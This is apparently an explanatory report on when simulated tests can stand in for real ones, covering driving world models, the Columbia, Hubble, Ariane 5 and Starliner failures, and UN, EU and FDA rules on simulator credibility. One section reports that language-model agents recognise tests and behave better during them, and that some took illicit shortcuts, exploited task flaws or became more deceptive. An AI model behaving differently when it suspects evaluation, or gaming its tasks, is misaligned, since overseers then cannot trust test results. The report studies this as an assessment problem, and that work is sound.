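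Using one simulator for both training and testing can also hide faults in driving software. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* and *X-World 1.6* (2026) both describe world models used for both purposes. Software that earns rewards in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the software learns to brake too late for a real road, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal the fault. Older simulators have a similar weakness. *LaWanle* (2026) excludes CARLA's benchmarks from its comparison because their game-engine images and few scripted scenes let driving software adapt to the simulator. Developers who train software in a world model should at least test it somewhere else.

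### What developers have published

Developers have good reason to want world models, because recordings don't react to the software under test. *LaWanle* cites experiments in scenes that do react, where two driving models, UniAD and VAD, encountered a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89% of its runs and VAD in 93%, although both had performed well on fixed recordings. World models extend this kind of test to routes and events that no car has recorded.

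Companies have published much less about whether the results agree with reality. Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety, but its announcement of the world model gives no figure for agreement with real drives. Wayve released GAIA-3, a successor to GAIA-2 for safety evaluation, in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports early studies in which simulated testing "closely mirrors" real driving results, but it gives no correlation. Wayve also rejected a fifth as many synthetic tests as before, though a test it keeps can still give the wrong result. The company is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models, which suggests that it doesn't regard the question as settled.

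Google researchers Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They use the company's video generator to evaluate the programs that control the robots. For *X-World 1.6*, the reported road evidence is that internal testers noticed qualitative improvements in software trained with the model.

Xiaomi researchers ran six versions of their driving software in the world model and in real vehicles. The two rankings of the versions matched for hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The paper doesn't explain the minus signs, which would make sense if one score counted good driving and the other counted failures.

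With only six versions, the strength of the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.99 for lane changes and from 0.09 to 0.98 for late braking. The matching order is better evidence, since six versions would fall into the right order by luck only once in 720 tries. But Xiaomi presents the two failure types as examples, so other types may have matched less well. If the six were successive releases, each better than the last, almost any sensible measure would also have ranked them correctly. The result makes the world model a credible tool for comparing Xiaomi's own versions on these two faults, but it provides little evidence of how often any version fails.

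### Systems that recognise a test

The systems discussed so far respond only to their inputs. A brake controller on a test bench applies the same pressure as on the road if it receives the same wheel speed and pedal signal. Simulation affects camera-based driving software more, because generated images never match real ones exactly, but there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to make the software look safer. An AI agent built on a large language model can work out from its instructions and surroundings that it is in a test. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test result no longer represents its behavior in real use, however accurate the simulation is.

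Let s be the share of tests that an agent recognises, b the rate at which it misbehaves in those, and m the rate in the rest. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in the tests = sb + (1 − s)m

An assessor usually wants to know how the system behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, because in real use there is no test to recognise. More tests of the same kind make the measured result more precise, but they don't separate this behaviour from the effect of recognising the test.

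peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a small attempt to separate them. The experiment used a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, and in some runs added one line to the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised 90% of the tests in some collection and these rates held throughout, the collection would show about 10% misbehaviour instead of 34%.

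peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task, and the added line may have acted partly as a reminder to behave. The 34% may also be too low, since the model could have recognised some tests without help. Still, the same model took almost no shortcuts in most of the artificial tasks in peralice's wider benchmark, yet exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. An assessor who saw only the artificial tasks would have thought it much more honest than it was.

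Developers measure the problem too. Anthropic examines a model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks, and scores how far the model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the results from the company's system card, the report it publishes with a new model:

| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
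|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card says almost nothing about which way awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. The objection matters because the missing information leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts, none of them among the 43%. Nobody knows what it would have done in those 43% had it not suspected a test. Without awareness, its rate could be anywhere from 1% to 44%, by the same arithmetic that gave such wide bounds for braking that drivers seldom tried. The upper end is very unlikely, but the transcripts alone can't rule it out. Awareness could even have made the model behave worse, if it concluded that nothing real was at stake.

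### Making tests harder to recognise

Reading a model's output is a poor way to tell whether it suspects a test. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's measurements for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The model showed clear signs of awareness in 7.6% of its turns. In 6.5% of turns, those signs appeared only in its internal activity, so someone reading the output would have missed about six in every seven cases. The problem persisted in June, when Anthropic described awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported significantly more verbalized awareness than in earlier models.

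One remedy is a more realistic test. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview working computer tools inside a sealed environment. Awareness was still about 30% higher than for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The tools did not solve the problem, and the comparison can't show how much they helped because both the model and the tests had changed.

Another option is to discard the results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of three sets of extreme scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said it recognised them as tests, so the company did not trust its behaviour there to show how it would act in a real emergency. That was the right decision for a safety case, but it left no evidence about the extreme situations the scenarios were meant to cover.

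Researchers can also intervene inside the model. The Mythos Preview card describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being tested, to see how it acts without them. When Anthropic did this to a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. This is the kind of measurement cheema asks for, because it shows the direction of the effect. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, since the intervention may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning. The altered model is a mapped proxy for the one customers use, so a safety case would have to argue that the two differ only in whether they suspect a test.

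## What happened when a model stood in for a real test and was wrong?

When a stand-in misleads engineers and a spacecraft fails, investigators often publish the details. Four such failures had three main causes. Engineers assessed debris damage to the space shuttle Columbia using a model far outside the conditions it had been validated for. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror used the same instrument to shape and approve it, so an error in the instrument affected both steps. The developers of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Starliner capsule left real components out of their tests.

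We can't estimate from these cases how often simulated evidence misleads. They are known because they failed, and no one has counted the simulations that were right. They also leave out the opposite mistake, because a simulation that wrongly shows a safe design to be unsafe causes no accident to investigate. The cases are more useful for showing how the people checking missed an error.

### Columbia and the Crater model

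About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing. The launch films did not show how much damage it had done, so engineers used Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a shuttle's heat-protection tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares Crater's limits with the values in the Columbia analysis.

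| Quantity | Crater's limits | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam's proportions, density and speed were within the limits, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest piece anyone had tested, or 640 times by the larger of the engineers' two estimates. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle.

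Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have exposed the aluminium underneath to extreme heat during re-entry. The engineers considered Crater conservative and discounted this prediction, because the model ignores the dense, strong bottom layer of each tile and had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris.

A model that is conservative for small debris can underestimate the damage from large debris. As an invented example, suppose a model overstates the depth of damage from a 1-inch block by 30% and predicts that depth grows in proportion to the block's size. If the real depth grows as the size to the power of 1.3, the model stops being conservative at about 2.4 inches. At 6 inches, the real damage is 32% deeper than predicted. Tests with small debris could not have ruled out a similar error in Crater.

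The foam had in fact hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of a carbon composite. For that material, the engineers had a similar equation, which others had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. According to that equation, impacts at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the composite. In the engineers' one scenario for the leading edge, the foam hit at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not penetrate, and they did no further analysis of the leading edge.

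Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Investigators later fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a leading-edge panel from another shuttle, and it made a hole of about 16 by 17 inches. They used an angle of 25 degrees, partly to allow for the foam's spin, so the test did not show what would have happened at 21 degrees. The test, sensor data and wreckage together convinced the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that the foam had breached the wing.

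Crater was used despite its known limits. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. His colleagues never fully explained their assumptions and uncertainty to the mission's managers, who declined to request images of the wing in orbit. There was no rule for handling results from outside the model's validation domain. Under such a rule, Crater's output would not have counted as evidence of safety, and somebody would have had to look at the wing.

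### Hubble's mirror and the instrument that shaped it

Hubble reached orbit in April 1990 and produced blurred images. It spread 70% of a star's light over a circle seven times as wide as the specification allowed. Its 2.4-metre main mirror was too flat towards the edge. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) put the error at ten times the tolerance.

Opticians at the Perkin-Elmer Corporation had polished the mirror until it matched an optical template of the ideal mirror. A reflective null corrector, a device made of two small mirrors and a lens, projected the template. The lens had to be positioned to within 0.01 millimetres, but it was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Most likely, a beam of light meant to reflect off the end of a measuring rod instead reflected off a cap on the rod, where some of the dark coating had broken away. The lens then needed to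 go further than its adjusting screws allowed, and somebody inserted spacers without investigating why.

The finished mirror matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, better than the contract required, but its real error was about 0.4 of a wavelength. Perkin-Elmer relied on the same device to verify the mirror, so repeating the test could not have exposed the fault. Similarly, extra runs of a digital twin cannot overcome the limit of 1/q set by a shared error.

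Two other instruments revealed the error. A refractive null corrector, made only of lenses, showed that the mirror had the wrong shape. An inverse null corrector, which imitated a perfect mirror, showed a fault in the reflective null corrector. Investigators later found that the refractive corrector was accurate to within 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse corrector to within 0.14, easily enough to detect an error of 0.4. Perkin-Elmer had dismissed both readings because it believed that only the reflective null corrector was precise enough for the job, but detecting a large error takes less precision than confirming that a mirror is perfect.

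The two warnings were also much stronger together than separately. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the opticians were 95% sure the reflective null corrector was right. If it was right, the inverse corrector had a 20% chance of showing such an error because of its own flaws, and the refractive one had a 10% chance. If it was wrong, both were certain to show the error. The chance that the reflective corrector was wrong is then 21% given only the inverse corrector's warning and 34% given only the refractive one's, so an optician might reasonably dismiss either. Given both warnings, the chance is 72% if the two instruments' flaws are independent. With any similar figures, it would be a mistake to explain away each warning separately.

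NASA had also arranged for Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror. Kodak checked its shape with two null correctors, one refractive and one reflective, and it matched both. The investigators had good reason to think the shape was correct, but NASA had chosen the Perkin-Elmer mirror for the telescope.

Testing the whole telescope at full accuracy would have cost about as much as its optical assembly. According to NASA, a much less demanding test would have caught an error this large, but the project considered some simple tests and rejected them. The senior scientists and managers did not know that any readings disagreed, and quality-assurance staff had no access to the area where opticians assembled the null corrector. The project therefore had no planned independent test and no procedure requiring someone outside the polishing team to resolve conflicting results.

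### Ariane 501 and the simulated guidance units

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996, veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

The system came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of its software aligned it before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, when the alignment no longer served any purpose. One value in that software depended on horizontal velocity, which builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5. The unit shut down when the software tried to convert this value to a 16-bit integer, because the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.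 The main computer then used the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Before the launch, engineers simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but they replaced both inertial units with specially written software modules. Those modules supplied the measurements a working unit would produce without running the real unit's software, so no simulated flight could trigger the fault.

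The engineers had originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. They dropped the plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics could not generate signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- The engineers could simulate failures of the units only with a model.
- The units worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulation in cycles of 6, which complicated the connection.

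The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. A system test has to check that the parts work together in the particular application, so the Board would have given up some accuracy to include the real units. Engineers could have demonstrated the guidance's precision separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

The first reason was also weaker than it looked. The supplier had tested the units rigorously against environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. The system tests therefore relied on a check that the supplier had never done. The units' good record on Ariane 4 could not replace that check, because those flights had much lower horizontal velocities.

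The Board would allow a simulator to replace a component only after a careful check that earlier tests had fully covered that component. An assessor could apply this to the hospital shuttle's brake controller. If the twin models the controller instead of running its real software, somebody has to show that bench tests of the controller covered every speed, load and sequence of commands the twin will simulate.

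### Starliner and the missing end-to-end test

Boeing's Starliner capsule flew to orbit without a crew in December 2019 and failed to reach the International Space Station. It had set its mission clock from the Atlas V rocket nearly 11 hours before launch, when the rocket had not yet set the correct countdown time, according to Orbiter.ch Space News' *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). So after separation, Starliner followed the wrong part of its schedule and missed the engine burn it needed.

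Boeing had tested the software in segments, using an emulator (a program that imitates hardware) in place of some flight equipment. Testing in segments can hide a clock error. If testers check the launch phase and stop at separation, the wrong time has not yet caused any harm. If they then set the clock correctly for the next test, they remove the error. Both segments pass, and only a continuous run from the countdown to the first burn would fail.

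The clock error prompted engineers to search the rest of the software during the flight. They found a second error, in the commands that separate the capsule from its service module before landing, and corrected it in time. The software had wrongly translated those commands for the service module's propulsion controller. A test that replaces the real controller with an emulator will not reveal this kind of error if the emulator's makers misunderstood the controller in the same way as the programmers.

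The review called for end-to-end tests using emulators similar enough to the flight system to uncover such problems, according to NASA's published summary. IPS News reported that the reviewers also wanted an end-to-end test before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible. Of their 80 final recommendations, 21 concerned testing and simulation (Via Satellite, 2020). The full list is confidential for commercial reasons, New Atlas reported, so outsiders cannot examine this case as closely as the other three.

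NASA's access to Boeing's simulation data also became a problem later. In 2024, Starliner carried two astronauts to the station, developed propulsion faults and returned without them. NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not used its limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight-simulator training data and so had not fully analysed the simulation failures. Those data might not have revealed the propulsion faults, but an assessor cannot judge how far to trust a simulator without examining its failures.

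### When simulation found what physical tests had missed

After the Ariane accident, investigators ran the inertial system's real software on a computer with the trajectory of the lost flight. The simulation reproduced the failure, which rigorous physical tests of the units had missed. Earlier simulations had also missed it because they left out the software that contained the fault. No test bench can reproduce a launcher's large accelerations in all three directions, so exposing the fault on the ground required simulated signals. The investigators already knew what had happened, which made the fault much easier to find, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a similar test by the supplier, with simulated acceleration signals and predicted flight data, would have exposed it before launch.

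Before Columbia's investigators tested the real material, their preliminary analysis suggested that foam hitting a flat plate of the carbon composite should break it, Spaceflight Now reported. Scott Hubbard, a member of the investigation board, stressed that this was uncertain because the real panels are curved.

The first foam shot at a real panel, number 6, produced only a 5.5-inch crack, which would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. But the neighbouring panels in that test were fibreglass copies, which may not have responded like real ones, so the physical test was itself partly a mapped proxy. For the next shot, the investigators put real panels beside panel 8 and turned the foam so that its full edge struck, which made the 16-by-17-inch hole. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* reports that a physics-based simulation of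 the impact on panel 8 agreed with the test. Nobody had compared Crater with a test using foam of that size.

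## What do regulators require before they accept simulated evidence?

NASA had no rule for handling a Crater result from outside the model's tested range. Regulators are now writing rules of that kind for driverless vehicles. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two sets, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Both accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible, but they leave much of that judgement to assessors.

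### Two UN rules with different legal force

R185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects and summarises the forum's documents.

R185 is legally still a draft, although the industry already talks about it as adopted. The United Nations notice of 30 July 2026 opened an objection period that ends on 30 January 2027. The draft will then count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement have objected. If it passes, it won't apply in countries that objected or that gave notice that they would not start applying it on that date.

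GTR 26 belongs to a separate agreement from 1998, whose members include the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a favourable vote in the forum formally establishes a global technical regulation. Each country should then start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so tells the forum why in writing. GTR 26 therefore already exists, but manufacturers don't have to follow it until a country adopts it.

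In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly investigates after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, warned the agency that a safety case under that system could become a "documentation exercise", and asked for independent assessment by the agency or outside experts. Without such a requirement, nobody outside the company would have to check the simulator before the vehicles carry passengers.

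The 1958 agreement has a different weakness, because one authority's check of the evidence serves every country that accepts the approval. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) record Switzerland asking whether R185's rules on the competence of authorities also bind countries that receive an approval. The British representative answered that they bind only the authority that grants it. This saves a lot of repeated work, but if that authority trusts a bad simulator, its mistake carries over to every other country that accepts the approval.

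### Coverage from three kinds of test

The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must support the safety case with virtual, track and real-road tests.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes R185, which requires an assessor to verify that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the claims in the safety case. Coverage is the degree to which the tests include the situations the vehicle will meet in its operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to drive. Those situations include normal driving, emergencies, and failures such as a dead sensor. The manufacturer has to explain its "methodology, metrics, and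 targets", so it proposes both the target and the evidence for meeting it.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates the paragraphs it quotes when it summarizes them as "miles driven is not evidence". They require coverage, but none of them rules out using mileage as well.

Combined coverage can also hide how much of the evidence is simulated. Suppose the shuttle's developer divides campus conditions into 200 combinations of weather, light, speed and pedestrian behaviour. The crew stages 60 of them on the track, and the twin runs all 200. Combined coverage is 100%, although the real shuttle has not been tested in 140 of the combinations. An assessor should ask for the number of combinations with real tests alongside the combined figure, and for the reasons to trust the twin in the rest.

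Coverage measures how varied the tests are, but it is weak evidence of how often the vehicle fails. If the crew staged each of the 200 combinations once and the shuttle always stopped, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% under the 3/n rule, even if the combinations were equally common. That is 15 times the limit in the shuttle's claim. The list of combinations is also a possible shared source of error, because if it omits a situation, the track, road and virtual tests can all reach their targets without testing it.

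### Who checks the simulator under R185?

UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer must first show that its test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria. The approval authority, or a technical service (a testing body that works for it), then assesses that evidence. Sidley notes that the draft GTR 26 would also let authorities demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

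The real tests used for comparison come mainly from the manufacturer. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. They add that even a simulator that passes supports only a bounded assessment. For instance, good agreement on stopping distances would not establish that the shuttle's cameras detect people reliably.

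According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to GTR 26 proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Crater lacked a rule like this. The requirement works for limitations the developer knows about, such as having no brake measurements on wet leaves, but not for those the developer hasn't noticed.

The authority may run its own tests, which the rules call confirmatory tests. In an April 2026 note summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explained that assessors can choose the scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. They may also run the tests virtually, within the toolchain's capability.

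An assessor can use a virtual confirmatory test in the manufacturer's own simulator to check whether the manufacturer picked easy scenarios, but not whether the simulator is accurate. Similarly, Perkin-Elmer's own instrument could not reveal the fault in Hubble's mirror. An assessor who doubts the simulator has to run physical tests on a track.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering society SAE International proposed in April letting assessors identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Assessors could also vary the tested scenarios to see whether the results were representative. This would give some protection against gaps in the manufacturer's list, since the assessor is likely to overlook different situations. It would work better if the assessor drew up a list before reading the manufacturer's.

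According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK reported in September that some of R185's requirements have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove the whole assessment section. Two authorities could reasonably check different things when a requirement has no assessment provision.

A guidance document is meant to reduce such differences. It provides explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text and covers the credibility of simulations, but it adds no new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. The forum had a version to consider in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). R185 could therefore be in force for about two months before its official guidance is adopted.

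The next phase of work has begun. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission has listed testing and credibility provisions that need more attention, including how to generate evidence for a safety case. Japan has proposed examining whether R185 needs extra requirements for systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. It is concerned that people can see little of how such a model produces driving decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

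### An international standard for virtual test environments

R185 requires credible simulators, and ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a common method for showing that a simulator is credible. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) with less consensus than a full standard needs. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work.

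The scheme qualifies the simulator's performance, the process by which people developed it, and the way people use it. The shuttle shows why all three matter:

- For performance, an assessor could compare the twin's stopping distances with measured ones.
- For process, the assessor could ask where the road-grip figure came from and whether anyone tested the code after the last change.
- For use, the assessor could check that nobody relied on a twin validated on dry asphalt for a claim about wet leaves.

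Crater would have failed on use, because engineers applied it to foam far larger than any debris anyone had tested.

Manufacturers, technical services and authorities can all apply the standard, so the independence of a qualification depends on who carries it out. Only a regulation, not the standard, can give an authority the power to demand tests. The standard can support an application under R185 but does not replace R185's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, who contributed to the standard, said he looked forward to seeing it cover "the latest advances in simulation methods", which include Wayve's own world models.

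### The EU's earlier rules

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It will probably also add R185 to its approval system, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Under the 2022 regulation, the type-approval authority judges the manufacturer's virtual toolchain. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the credibility rules as covering the team's experience, its proofs and the traceability of its documents. The paper calls the rules a useful baseline, but general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. The authority therefore has considerable freedom to decide which physical tests the simulator must match, and how closely.

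The paper's more serious criticism is that this regulation and four other frameworks were designed to assess single models, whereas a driving simulator combines many. Suppose the assessor accepts any part of the shuttle's twin whose error changes the stopping distance by no more than 0.5 metres. The camera model detects pedestrians 0.1 seconds too early, which shortens the simulated stop by 0.5 metres at 5 metres per second. The brake model is 5% too strong, which shortens it by another 0.24 metres. Both parts pass, but the complete twin's stopping distance is 0.74 metres too short. A test of the whole shuttle would reveal this problem, which tests of the separate parts would miss unless somebody added up the errors.

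Authorities in the EU run tests themselves. The European Commission published a first interpretation of the regulation in early 2024 and added guidance on safety management and remote management a year later. A second addendum covers the authorities' tests and the operational design domain (European Commission, 2025).

### Medical devices and air traffic control

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) final 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models for medical devices uses the risk-based approach of the ASME standard V&V 40. A manufacturer can support a model with bench tests, measurements in animals or patients, or comparisons across a population. The guidance separates these from calibration evidence, which shows only that a model fits the data used to tune it. R185's combined coverage would be easier to interpret if manufacturers had to separate their evidence similarly.

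The FDA guidance is nonbinding and covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not standalone machine-learning models. It would suit the shuttle's braking equation much better than a world model.

| Instrument | Who checks the simulator? | Real tests for comparison | May the authority test for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R185 | Approval authority or technical service | Mainly the manufacturer's track and road tests | Yes, in reality or virtually |
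| GTR 26 | Depends on national law | The same kinds of test | Depends on national law |
| EU 2022/1426 | Type-approval authority | Physical tests, under qualitative criteria | Yes |
| FDA guidance | FDA reviewers | Bench, animal, patient or population data | It can ask the manufacturer for more evidence |

Air traffic control has no regulatory framework for digital twins yet, so the team behind the UK airspace twin had to work out for itself which claims to support. It still has to set many of the thresholds.

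### Does monitoring supply the missing evidence or move the test onto the road?

None of these driving rules can establish how often rare failures occur before approval. R185 requires reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including conditions at and beyond the edge of the operational design domain. The EU rules restrict where the vehicle may drive. Both rely on in-service monitoring to find what the earlier tests missed.

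Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects to this arrangement in the EU regulation. An automated vehicle's behaviour emerges from its interactions with an open environment, so nobody can fully inspect it in a laboratory. The regulation therefore restricts where the vehicle drives, uses scenarios to test its overall behaviour, and relies more on road tests and surveillance after sale. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in an experiment. Type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards.

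The argument for approving a vehicle before its rare failures are known is that no approval process could identify them beforehand. Waymo could reach the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation only by carrying passengers, so waiting to learn a vehicle's rare failures would keep it off the road permanently.

The reply is right about the evidence, but it doesn't remove Eriksson's objection, because monitoring often detects a fault through the harm it causes. Suppose the hospital's shuttle encounters people 40 times a day and fails to stop in 5 of every 1,000 encounters. The first failure will come after about five days on average, so monitoring would expose the fault quickly, but only after the shuttle had failed to stop for someone.

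Smaller faults take much longer to detect. If the true rate is 1.2 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 165,000 encounters, or 11 years with one shuttle, for an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000. A larger fleet would reach that number sooner by exposing more people each year. The public's risk therefore depends on how fast the operator expands and what would make it stop, and an approval could set conditions on both.

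Regulators also hope to learn from less harmful events. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to the October document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

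That is a good score, but crashes are so rare that most warnings would still be false. Suppose 1 stretch of driving in 10,000 contains a crash, and a warning goes off in 80% of the stretches with a crash and 20% of those without. Only about 1 warning in 2,500 would come from a crash. Engineers can use the measure to decide where to look, and a rise in warnings after a software update would be worth investigating, but the number of warnings is not an estimate of the crash rate.

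Monitoring also needs the right records. R185 requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data, which helps investigators after a crash, but a recorder can't supply a quantity that no sensor measured, such as the wear of the shuttle's brake pads. Consumer Reports asks for the distance driven with the system engaged. Without that distance, a crash count can't distinguish three crashes in 100,000 miles from three in 100 million.

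### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), and it has since argued for the system's use across the EU. Despite its name, FSD only assists a driver, who must stay attentive, so the relevant UN rule is Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, not R185. Regulation No. 171 has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains (EUR-Lex).

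RDW won't publish its reasons for concluding that FSD is safe, or how it evaluated the system. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that Tesla had pressed the authority since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential, citing emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request. RDW said that disclosure would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), RDW made that decision on its own judgement and not because Tesla had asked. Six other European regulators, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release FSD test data.

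The dispute had started in June over American safety statistics that Tesla had given to several regulators. Tesla had compared FSD crashes that set off an airbag with a federal rate that also included minor crashes. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, this method would make one of two identical groups of cars look five times safer than the other. Tesla had also compared its cars with an American average that includes many older vehicles, whose average age is over 12 years.

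The Dutch regulator RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data and said it had not relied on Tesla's figures (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). In October, *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reported that an EU vote on the system might follow in December.

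If RDW did ignore Tesla's statistics, the flaws in those statistics do not undermine the approval. But the approval then rests on RDW's own tests, and the public knows only that they were extensive and took place on closed tracks and public roads. The tests may have been excellent, but the strength of the approval as evidence depends on how likely an unsafe system would have been to pass them, which outsiders cannot estimate. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council made much the same point when he said that the public could only trust RDW to have done the necessary work.

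Some secrecy is defensible, because detailed test scenarios could reveal how Tesla's software works, and future applicants could tune their systems to them. But RDW could publish the number of kilometres driven, the range of conditions, the limits it applied and the number of times the system exceeded them without revealing the scenarios or how the software works. Similarly, publishing a table of paired results for a simulator under R185 would reveal very little about its code and would let outsiders calculate how many real failures the simulator missed.

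Before the Dutch approval, Avenoso (2026) wrote in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's systems for transparency and investigation had not kept up with vehicle software.

Outsiders can also take their own measurements. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026) describes tests of a production car's lane-change assistance on public roads, mainly using lidar. Approval tests normally take place on proving grounds, where the narrow range of conditions provides little evidence of behaviour elsewhere. The researchers expect road tests to make independent checks cheaper and easier. A few such drives could reveal that a system regularly changes lanes too close to other cars, but an outside team would need a fleet to measure the rate of a failure that happens once in a million miles.
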